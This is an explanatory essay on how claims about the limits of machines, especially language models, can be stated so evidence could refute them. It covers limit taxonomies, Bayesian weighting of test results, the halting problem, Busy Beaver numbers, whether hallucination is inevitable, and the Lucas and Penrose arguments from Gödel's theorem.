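# Limits on what machines can do: how they are argued for, and what would refute them

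## What a claim about machine limits has to specify

A limit claim is a statement that some class of machines cannot do some task, either now or ever. Such claims are older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Roger Penrose has argued that no computer can match a mathematician's insight, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Most recent claims concern language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. These models now usually take in images too and are trained further by trial and reward. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) treats Lovelace's remark as an early expression of the scepticism now directed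 at them.

When people say a machine "cannot" do something, they may mean either of two kinds of limit. A principled limit rests on logic, mathematics, physics or the nature of the task, so if the argument for it is sound, it applies even to machines that nobody has built yet. A performance limit rests on tests in which the systems available at the time did badly, so it may not hold for the next release. People often report a performance limit in words that only a principled one would justify.

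### Rewriting "machines cannot reason"

No test could refute the claim "machines cannot reason", because a defender can answer any success by saying that the machine was not the kind they meant or that what it did wasn't really reasoning. The claim has to specify several things before it can be refuted, including which machines it covers and what counts as reasoning.

A claim about machine limits has to specify which systems it covers. "Machines" could mean every possible computer, every neural network or the chatbots on sale this year. Even within a single product, it can be unclear what counts as part of the machine. The model at its core takes in text and returns scores for what might come next, while the software around it, called a harness, manages its memory, tools and attempts. Reasonable people disagree about whether a language model can multiply two long numbers if it does so by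 writing and running a short program, so the claim has to specify whether that counts. Here, the class is any system with a language model at its core, including the harness.

The word "reason" then has to be replaced by a task. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) lists abilities that a sceptic might expect language models never to have, including learning a new board game just by reading the rules, which could serve as the task. The game should have been published after the system's training ended, because otherwise the training data may contain test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. A player can reason well and still lose, so the task is an imperfect measure of reasoning. Every task that replaces a word leaves a gap of this kind, and whoever makes the claim should examine it before the test.

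A claim that a system cannot win a game has to specify how reliably it would need to win. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's capability by its probability of success under a fixed computing budget, and uses two thresholds: one just above zero, below which success is statistically impossible, and a higher one that marks reliable success. On many tasks, a model falls between the two and succeeds occasionally. "Cannot win" may therefore mean that the system never wins or that it doesn't win reliably. A single honest win refutes the first claim but barely weakens the second.

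A claim about machine limits has to specify a computing budget as well as a pass mark. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the same model can fail a problem when allowed few steps but solve it when allowed many. If the claim doesn't specify a budget, a sceptic can dismiss a success for using too much computation, and an enthusiast can blame any failure on too small a budget.

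Most limit claims also compare the machine with people, often without saying which people or under what conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a case where the conditions decided the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced. Another problem is judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence, as when a critic demands near-perfect grammar from a model but forgives people's slips. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this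 "anthropofabulation", a term it takes from Buckner.

A deadline and a judge complete the list. "Never" has no date on which its author loses. And somebody has to rule on the hard cases, preferably somebody whom both sides accepted beforehand. With all of this in place the slogan might read:

> No system with a language model at its core, on public sale before 1 January 2030, will learn a board game from its printed rules alone and win at least 60 of 100 games against club players. The players must have the same rules and the same three hours to prepare. The system must have no human help and cost less than $1,000 per game. The game must have come out after the system's training ended. Three tournament referees, whom both sides name in advance, will decide the result from the game records.

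The numbers are arbitrary, and the sentence is much duller and narrower than the one it replaces. A system that met its criterion might still reason badly about medicine or law. The advantage of the new claim is that evidence could refute it.

### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters can check whether a question is ready by asking whether a clairvoyant could answer it. The clairvoyant can read every future newspaper and instrument but has no judgment, and must be able to say whether the event happened without asking what anybody meant. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, called this the clarity test and said its purpose was to make sure that "we know what we are talking about". Many forecasters call it the clairvoyance test.

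*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote for its users, has a good example of a question that is too vague: "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo, a driverless-taxi firm, could be said to have expanded when it issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. The question needs resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast or wager has come true.

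"Machines cannot reason" fails the check because the clairvoyant could not settle the dispute even with every transcript that any machine will ever produce. The board-game version does better, but it still needs to specify a rating band for "club players", whether "without human help" allows an engineer to restart a crashed program, and what happens if the seller withdraws the system halfway through the match. Criteria normally need several rounds of such revision, and an opponent with money at stake usually finds the gaps fastest.

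Some claims about machine limits will never be precise enough for a clairvoyant to settle, however long people work on them. For example, no instrument reading settles whether a machine *really* understands a poem. For topics that are hard to score objectively, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes measures that reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' judgments. Applied to a claim about machine limits, this approach would produce a question a clairvoyant could answer, such as whether most members of a named panel will say in 2030 that some machine understands poetry. But that question is about the panel's opinion, so a sceptic who bet against it and lost could still believe that no machine understands poetry.

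### The possible grounds of a limit

A testable claim still needs a supporting reason, and that reason determines what could refute the claim. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models into five types by the computational obstacle they invoke: uncomputability, intractability, unlearnability, insufficient capacity to represent the answer, and what he calls a category error. A sixth type, which his scheme leaves out, concerns the physical resources that computation requires.

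A problem is *uncomputable* if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that faster hardware does not help. But a proof that a problem is uncomputable shows that machines are less capable than people only if people can solve that problem, which is usually the disputed premise.

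*Intractable* problems have a solution procedure, but the computation it needs in the worst case appears to grow too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. A familiar example is finding the shortest route through a long list of cities. Guerzhoy's example is Jerry Fodor's argument that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event leaves unchanged. The qualification "worst case" matters a lot in such arguments, since delivery firms find good routes every day even though finding the shortest one is intractable. Walsh, who thinks complexity does set real limits, grants that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but adds that there are limits on how good the heuristics can be.

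A task can also be computable, and take little computation to perform, yet still be *unlearnable*, meaning that no feasible number of examples and amount of computation would lead a training process to the right program. Guerzhoy puts Yann LeCun's argument that human-level language needs an internal model of the world, and that language models lack one, in this category. He also includes a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that human-level AI cannot come from learning. In his view, their proof shows only that some functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions about complexity, not that human-level language is among them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, describes a stricter limit called indistinguishability, in which two different causes produce identical data, so no amount of that data can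 tell them apart. An argument about feasible data weakens as data and computers get cheaper, but an argument from indistinguishability weakens only if somebody supplies a new kind of data.

Sometimes the design is *unable to represent* the answer, however it is trained. An n-gram model, for example, predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. It cannot add two integers longer than that window, because part of the problem falls outside it. Results like this can often be proved, but they apply only to the design in the proof, and an engineer can get around them by changing the design.

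Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key is an example of a task that is *physically too costly*. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. There are 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, so even on the generous assumption that each trial erases only one bit, trying them all would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun puts out roughly 10³⁴ joules in a year, so the search would need its entire output for more than 10²² years, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.

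That is about as solid as a limit gets, but it is easy to overstate. It applies to brute force on ordinary hardware, so an attacker might still find a flaw in the cipher, guess how a careless program chose the key, or steal it. A general-purpose quantum search would need on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. The physics implies that no machine can try every key, which is a weaker claim than that no machine can read the message. People make the same mistake whenever they calculate what an exhaustive search would require and conclude that the task is out of reach. Chess programs, for example, do not examine every possible game. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify physical limits on memory and computing power as intractability, which is defensible, but the energy requirement depends on the laws of physics and would stand even if every open question in complexity theory were resolved in the machine's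 favour.

The last kind is the *category claim* that nothing the machine puts out will ever count as the real thing. Guerzhoy's example is a 2023 newspaper essay in which Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT is not. Guerzhoy thinks it more charitable to read this as a category claim, on which the program would not be thinking morally even if its text were flawless. It could also be read as a prediction that no such program will ever produce text that looks like good moral reasoning. Asking whether a perfect performance would change someone's mind shows which of these they mean. If it wouldn't, no test bears on the claim, and the dispute is philosophical.

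Guerzhoy also divides the claims about computability and complexity into definite and hedged ones. The definite claim that human-level language is uncomputable needs a proof, while the hedged claim that it may be uncomputable is a conjecture or a report of intuition, compatible with anything a machine later does. He counts Fodor's argument as hedged because Fodor does not claim that people solve the frame problem exactly every time. In ordinary debate, people tend to drop the hedge as they repeat the argument.

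Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments are about learnability, including several that appear to invoke something stronger. If that is right, much of the dispute over what machines can do "in principle" is about how much data and computation training would need, which can be investigated by training systems. This finding depends partly on his method. When a critic says that language models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy by default reads this as a claim about learning, because sufficiently large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions. He also works from a collection of prominent cases, not a representative sample. Still, his default seems fair to most of the critics he discusses, since few of them offer a proof that a network could not represent the mechanism.

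Guerzhoy also makes a more contentious point about an assumption behind arguments from intractability and unlearnability. These arguments rely on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no quick method of solution. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy argues that this reliance creates a difficulty for physicalists, who hold that people are wholly physical. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. His own remarks about worst cases suggest a third possibility, that the problem is intractable in general but evolution faced an easy instance. The conjecture could then still be true, but this would give the sceptic little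 support, since engineers might be facing an easy instance too.

### Why successes and failures weigh differently

One sound success refutes a claim that machines can never do something, but no number of failures proves it. A later attempt could always succeed, and a failed test often has causes unrelated to the ability in question. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary ones: the model's output varies from run to run, the question is ambiguously worded, or the program that reads the answer misreads it. On its account, a single failure does not show what caused it.

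Cognitive scientists since Chomsky (1965) have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour on a given occasion. Performance can understate competence, as when a nervous student fails a test on material they know, or overstate it, as when a student who knows nothing passes by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf define the two terms without presuming that the machine has human-like knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily use the distinction to discount a model's successes but seldom to excuse its failures.

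A capable model can fail a test for several reasons, one of which is that the test may demand an extra skill. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model tracks grammar. They asked it which of two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", is better English, and they checked directly which sentence it gives the higher probability. The models often looked more competent on the direct check, because answering a question *about* grammar is a separate skill. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that if language models have any competence, those probabilities are the natural place to look for it. Researchers can't check them when a company sells access to a model's answers but withholds the probabilities.

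A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. They tested it on a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. Anyone who had allowed it only a few rounds would have recorded a failure of common sense. Sometimes one mechanism inside a network also interferes with another. Small networks that have already formed a general method for modular addition can keep giving wrong answers for a while because of the answers they have memorised.

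These points don't excuse every failure, but an excuse deserves consideration if it makes a prediction that can be tested. Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet in a set of letter analogies and found that the models' scores dropped. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without tools. If they are right, a model's scores should recover when it has a tool for counting.

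The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling method, tools and so on), it reliably succeeds across many instances when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They test whether the output is directed at the task by checking that it changes when something relevant to the task changes, but not when something irrelevant does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it would still answer 57 if 23 were replaced with 24, so it was never adding. The same procedure exposes a model that has memorised a test, because it no longer succeeds when given fresh questions.

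On Millière and Rathkopf's account, one set of conditions is enough to affirm a capability, but denying it requires ruling out every set, including prompts that nobody has thought of. That may be too generous to machines, because taken strictly it makes "this model cannot do it" nearly impossible to establish by testing. This is a good reason to state the conditions in the claim, so that "cannot" becomes "cannot with these tools and this budget". They acknowledge that their test also has gaps. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input is relevant. For a success to be sound on their account, the system must have been doing the task, though not necessarily in the human way. A giant table of memorised sums, for example, is not competence at addition, whereas a general method is, even one that no person would use.

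### How far one result should move a belief

We can quantify the imbalance with Bayes' rule, which weighs each hypothesis by how probable it made the result. Suppose someone believes with probability 0.8 that a class of systems cannot do some task. If the limit is real, a system still has a 0.05 chance of passing the test, through leaked answers or sloppy marking. If it isn't, the chance is only 0.6, because the prompt may be poor or the budget too small.

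- After a pass, belief in the limit is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.
- After a failure, it is (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.76 / 0.84, or about 0.90.

A pass makes a confident sceptic doubtful, while a failure changes the sceptic's confidence by ten points. Ten more failures with the same bad prompt would add little evidence, because they share a cause.

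The size of the imbalance depends on the quality of the test. If the testers try many prompts, supply good tools and spend freely, so that a system without the limit would pass 95% of the time, a failure raises belief in the limit to about 0.99. If the questions have been on the internet for years, so that even a system with the limit has a 30% chance of passing, a pass lowers belief only to about 0.67. It can therefore be reasonable for a sceptic to give little weight to a pass on an old public test, or for an enthusiast to give little weight to a failure after ten minutes of testing.

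### When changing the test is fair

Sceptics who respond to a passed test with a harder one are often accused of moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are. But suppose a system wins its 60 board games, and it then emerges that the designer had posted a draft of the rules, with strategy notes, a year before the system's training ended. It is fair to ask for a rematch with a game whose rules were not available during training, because the fault is specific, anyone could have objected to it without knowing the score, and the rematch tests the same claim at the same pass mark.

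A sceptic may instead say that board games never had much to do with reasoning. This too can be honest, since people do discover that a task needed less than they had supposed, usually by watching a machine do it some other way. But the sceptic should then concede that the claim as written was false. They should also accept, though people tend to overlook this, that their sense of which tasks need reasoning is unreliable, because they were sure that only a reasoner could pass. In the worked example, belief has fallen to 0.25, and a new claim about a slightly harder task doesn't start again at 0.8 unless a new argument supports it. The sceptic is being evasive if they make the new claim with the old confidence, or if they retreat to a category claim that no result could refute and still talk as though it were a forecast.

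Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit on language models to name in advance a capability that would make them say they were wrong. Around 2021, he himself thought that training on next-word prediction could not produce coherent text longer than a few paragraphs, and models have since passed that limit. He observes that physical laws explain why towers and balloons will not reach the Moon, whereas the limits people propose for language models are closer to assumptions. One candidate on his list is that language models have a finite computational depth, so they should be unable to reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. This is reasonable to expect of a model that must answer at once, but it stops holding when the model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, so the mistake was in which systems the claim covered.

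He is less sure who bears the burden of proof, and he still expects something to impede exponential growth, though he doesn't know what. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 advise against strong assumptions about upper limits while experts disagree. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) collects reactions to this advice, including one from Yampolskiy, who compares it with cryptography, where people plan for the worst case by default. The advice is a good rule for planning, but it is not evidence that the limits are absent. Anyone who cites it against a claim that machines have a particular limit still has to show a machine exceeding that limit.

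Believers in unlimited progress also change the terms of a test after the fact, by blaming each failure on the prompt and promising that the next attempt will go better. Like sceptics, they should state before the test how many attempts, which tools and how much money will count as a fair try. They should then accept a failure under those terms as evidence for the limit.

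## The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

The firmest known limits on machines come from two theorems of the 1930s. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic that is precise enough for a machine to use leaves some arithmetical questions open. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve certain exactly stated problems. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but people disagree about what follows from them. Some have used them to argue that language models will always make things up and that no computer can equal a human mathematician.

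### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which, even for a short program. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is that no such number exists. Showing whether this program stops would therefore settle the conjecture.

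The halting problem asks for a single program that settles every case of this kind. Call it H. It would take the text of any program P and any input x, and it would always stop and output "halts" if P eventually stops on x, or "runs forever" if P doesn't. Turing's argument, in the form that textbooks now give it, shows that H cannot exist:

1. Suppose that somebody has written H.
2. Use H to write another program, D. It takes the text of a program P and runs H to find out what P would do if its input were its own text. (This is less odd than it sounds. A program that counts words can count the words in its own text.)
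3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text.
5. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops, so H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong again.
6. H was supposed to be right on every input, so nobody can have written it.

The proof gives a procedure that takes the text of any program claimed to solve the halting problem and constructs an input which that program gets wrong. The programmer can patch the program with the right answer for that input, but the patched version is a new program, and the same procedure constructs another input that the new version gets wrong.

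The theorem rules out a single program that always answers and is right on every input. A program can still always answer if it is sometimes wrong, or avoid errors if it outputs "unknown" on hard cases. Either kind must fail on infinitely many inputs, because a programmer could correct a finite number of failures with a table of answers, and the result would be H. But these failures can still be rare in practice. Large classes of programs are also easy to judge. For example, any program without loops or recursion halts. When a program does halt, running it for long enough will show this, so the difficulty is in confirming that a program never halts.

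Turing's proof also concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ internal states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps with no new input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. The halting problem for a laptop is therefore solvable in principle, although 2ⁿ is so large that nobody could wait that many steps.

People often apply Turing's theorem more widely than it allows. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method can keep a superintelligent machine under control, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem in such arguments. That theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property,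 unless all such functions or none have it. Fox finds that traits such as being moral or contained do not generally meet the theorem's conditions, so it may be possible to decide whether a machine has them. Besides, an engineer needs a proof only about the machine being built, rather than a method that works on every possible machine, and can choose a design for which such a proof is feasible.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

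The mathematician Tibor Radó invented the Busy Beaver game in 1962 to give a very simple example of an uncomputable function. It uses Turing machines, the minimal computers in Turing's proof. Each machine moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, and a short table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which of its n states it enters next. When started on a tape of all 0s, some n-state machines run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it halts.

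A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines. One could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, it never would. So no such program exists. Some individual values are known, however. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online collaboration of mostly amateur contributors completed a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes that proof.

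Experts had twice thought this kind of result out of reach. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of the value of S(4) twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5), although a five-state machine that ran for 47,176,870 steps was already known. The uncomputability of S supported neither view, because it rules out a single method that computes S(n) for every n. S(5) is one number, so some program prints it.

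The proof uses the kind of program that the halting theorem permits. After removing duplicates, the collaboration had 181,385,789 five-state machines to classify. It wrote a series of programs called deciders, each of which outputs "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown", and passed each decider's unknowns to the next. The deciders could not classify thirteen machines, so people wrote a separate proof for each. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof assistant Coq, which checks formal proofs line by line, then verified the whole argument.

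The six-state case is open. Of the roughly 33 billion machines to classify, Blanchard and colleagues count about 1,214 that nobody has settled. One of them, Antihydra, starts from the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if the sequence at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in coin flips, the chance of this ever happening is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. But nobody knows how to prove that it won't happen, and the problem resembles others that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. Alluding to Brady, Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

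Any fixed set of axioms has definite limits on what it can prove about larger machines. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. A proof within ZF of the value of S(748), the most steps a 748-state machine can take before halting, would settle whether this machine halts. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if ZF is consistent, no such proof exists. This limit applies equally to people and computers that reason from ZF.

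### Whether language models must hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalisation, Turing's style of reasoning, to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucinations.

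Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that takes a prompt and always returns an output. They also assume a "ground truth", a computable rule that assigns exactly one correct output to every prompt. A model hallucinates if it ever departs from this rule. Now list all the models of some broad kind, such as all those that answer in a reasonable time, including every stage of their training, and list all the possible prompts. With invented answers the start of the table might look like this:

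| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **red** | blue | blue |
| Model 2 | blue | **blue** | red |
| Model 3 | red | red | **green** |
| Ground truth | blue | green | red |

The ground truth differs from Model 1's answer on the first prompt, from Model 2's on the second, and so on down the diagonal, so every model on the list is wrong on at least one prompt. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result by making the correct output for the nth prompt differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model n is then wrong on the nth prompt and every prompt after it.

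The proof is mathematically sound, but it defines the correct answers as whatever the models did not output, and nobody has shown that the facts of chemistry or history are arranged in this way. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one. That is true for some questions. A model that had to answer every halting question would make mistakes, for example, and they list other problems from logic that are undecidable or require a great deal of computation. But the argument doesn't explain why a model gets a birthday wrong. They also acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult an outside source of facts, because it concerns models that learn only from examples of prompts and correct outputs.

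Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It can still give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

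The two sides differ over whether "I don't know" is an error. Xu and colleagues allow one correct output per prompt, so a refusal is wrong unless it happens to be that output. Kalai and colleagues accept "I don't know" for any prompt. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once a model answers any question it has not seen in training, that answer is wrong in some formal world. A smaller difference is that Xu and colleagues let the truth be anything, whereas someone who builds a database already knows part of what is true.

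A system that always abstains is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) claims no new theorem but describes the remaining limit as a trade-off: on some problems, a system cannot both avoid all false answers and guarantee an answer over a large enough range of inputs. The deciders in the Busy Beaver proof face the same trade-off. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a related proof by Bastounis and colleagues that a system which reasons consistently and always answers will hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one within basic arithmetic. Here too, a system can avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know". The paper does not apply the theorem directly to current language models, because it doesn't claim that they reason as consistently as the theorem requires.

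Even if a model that must always answer makes infinitely many errors, they may almost never occur in use. There are infinitely many prompts longer than a million pages, for example, and nobody will ever type one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger version of the result of Xu and colleagues. They also prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be as small as one likes. The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. They conclude that when a real model fails, its designers should blame the data or the algorithm, not computability theory. That seems right, but their guarantee may be of little practical use. They assume nothing about how the true answers are organised, so "enough"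 data could be far more than anyone will ever collect.

Kalai and colleagues have a more ordinary explanation for the wrong birthdays. If a fact follows no pattern and appears only once in the training data, a model has little to learn it from. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Test designers can change the scoring whenever they like, but they couldn't change a consequence of the halting theorem.

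### Turing, Lucas and the human exception

Several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that people escape the limits that bind machines, usually from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. If a formal system can do basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then it can neither prove nor refute some statement about whole numbers. Gödel represented formulas and proofs as numbers, which let him write an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also verify that the proof existed and so prove the opposite of G, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it amounts to the claim that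 it has no proof in the system.

The same thing happens with programs. Suppose the decider H may now output "unknown" but is never wrong, and D stops only when H outputs "runs forever". If D runs on its own text, either definite answer from H would be false, so H must output "unknown" and D runs forever. A person can work out that D runs forever, but H cannot output that answer, which looks like a case of human insight going beyond a machine.

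Turing considered this "mathematical objection" in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He accepted that any particular machine will fail on some question, but pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have no reason to be very pleased when a machine does. He also noted that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, since another may answer the question correctly and no one can beat all machines at once. In a 1947 lecture he had made what may be the more important point: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem constrains a system that makes no mistakes, and mathematicians do make them.

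The Oxford philosopher John Lucas put the argument in its best-known form in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, which he read to a society in 1959 and published in 1961. In outline it runs:

1. Suppose that a machine M is an accurate model of a human mind.
2. The arithmetical statements that M can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, because the mind is and can.
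4. By Gödel's theorem, F has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove, so M cannot produce G as true.
5. The human mind can see that G is true.
6. The mind can therefore do something that M cannot, so M is not an accurate model of it. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

The weak point is step 5, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 in reply to an earlier version of the argument. A person can establish that *if* F is consistent, G is true, but F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person would also need to know that F is consistent, and if F is complicated enough to describe a human mind, there is no reason to think that anyone could tell. In the example with programs, a person knows that D runs forever only if they know that H is never wrong. If H were a few million lines of code, someone who looked at it would have no idea whether it was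 ever wrong.

Lucas's best answer is that he doesn't have to know that the system is consistent, because he is only replying to someone else's claim. The mechanist, who holds that minds are machines, must produce a specific machine and assert that it is equivalent to Lucas's mind. Lucas then asks whether the machine's formal system, F, is consistent. If it isn't, it proves every statement, including 0 = 1, and is no model of a mind. If the mechanist says it is consistent, Lucas takes his word for it and asserts F's Gödel sentence, G. This works against a mechanist who claims to know that some specific, consistent machine is equivalent to Lucas. But a mechanist can believe that people are machines without claiming to know which ones, just as a person can believe that they have a genome without knowing its sequence. The machine could also use the mechanist's assurance. If someone adds "F is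 consistent" to its axioms, it can derive G as Lucas does.

Lucas could say that the machine with the new axiom is a different machine. Strictly, it is, and it has its own Gödel sentence. But a person who accepts an assurance also gains a new belief, so it is hard to see why only the machine should count as a different reasoner afterwards.

Sentences like this exist for people too. Consider "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If he asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so, but few people would conclude from this that everyone else's mind is more powerful than his.

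Gödel drew a more careful conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine, or there are arithmetical problems of a certain simple type that the human mind can never solve, whatever axioms people discover. Both might be true. He hoped that every problem has a solution and so favoured the view that minds surpass machines, but he didn't claim that the theorem proved it. He allowed that some finite rule might produce all the axioms that people find evident, but said that people could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct. The question of whether Antihydra halts has the right form to be one of his unsolvable problems, but the only evidence that it is one is that nobody has managed to solve it.

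### Penrose's second argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added a new one that was meant to avoid Putnam's objection. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematical reasoning I am capable of.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So if the supposition is right, F is sound.
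3. Let F′ be F with the supposition added as an axiom. If the supposition is right, F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, given the supposition.
5. I reached this conclusion with my own reasoning and the supposition, and F′ contains exactly these. So F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which no sound system can do.
6. The supposition is therefore false, whatever F is.

This is cleverer than Lucas's argument because the mathematician's confidence in F comes from her confidence in herself, so she never has to check that F is consistent.

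The philosopher David Chalmers, who reviewed the book in 1995, argued that this confidence causes the contradiction. He showed that a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness, and who can reason about her own beliefs, can derive a contradiction without supposing that she is a machine. If so, step 2 must be rejected, and the argument then shows nothing about machines. This seems to be the most damaging reply, since it would apply equally to a mind that was not computational.

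The logician Solomon Feferman, also in 1995, found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of the logic, though he thought Penrose could probably repair them. His main complaint was that mathematicians find proofs by trial and error, analogy and guesswork, rather than by working through the consequences of fixed axioms, so a theorem about formal systems reveals little about how they work. Feferman was himself inclined to doubt that the mind is a computer, but he didn't think Gödel's theorem gave him any reason to doubt it. His complaint doesn't help Penrose's opponents much, because a computer can also proceed by trial and error, and everything it outputs still belongs to a set that some program can list.

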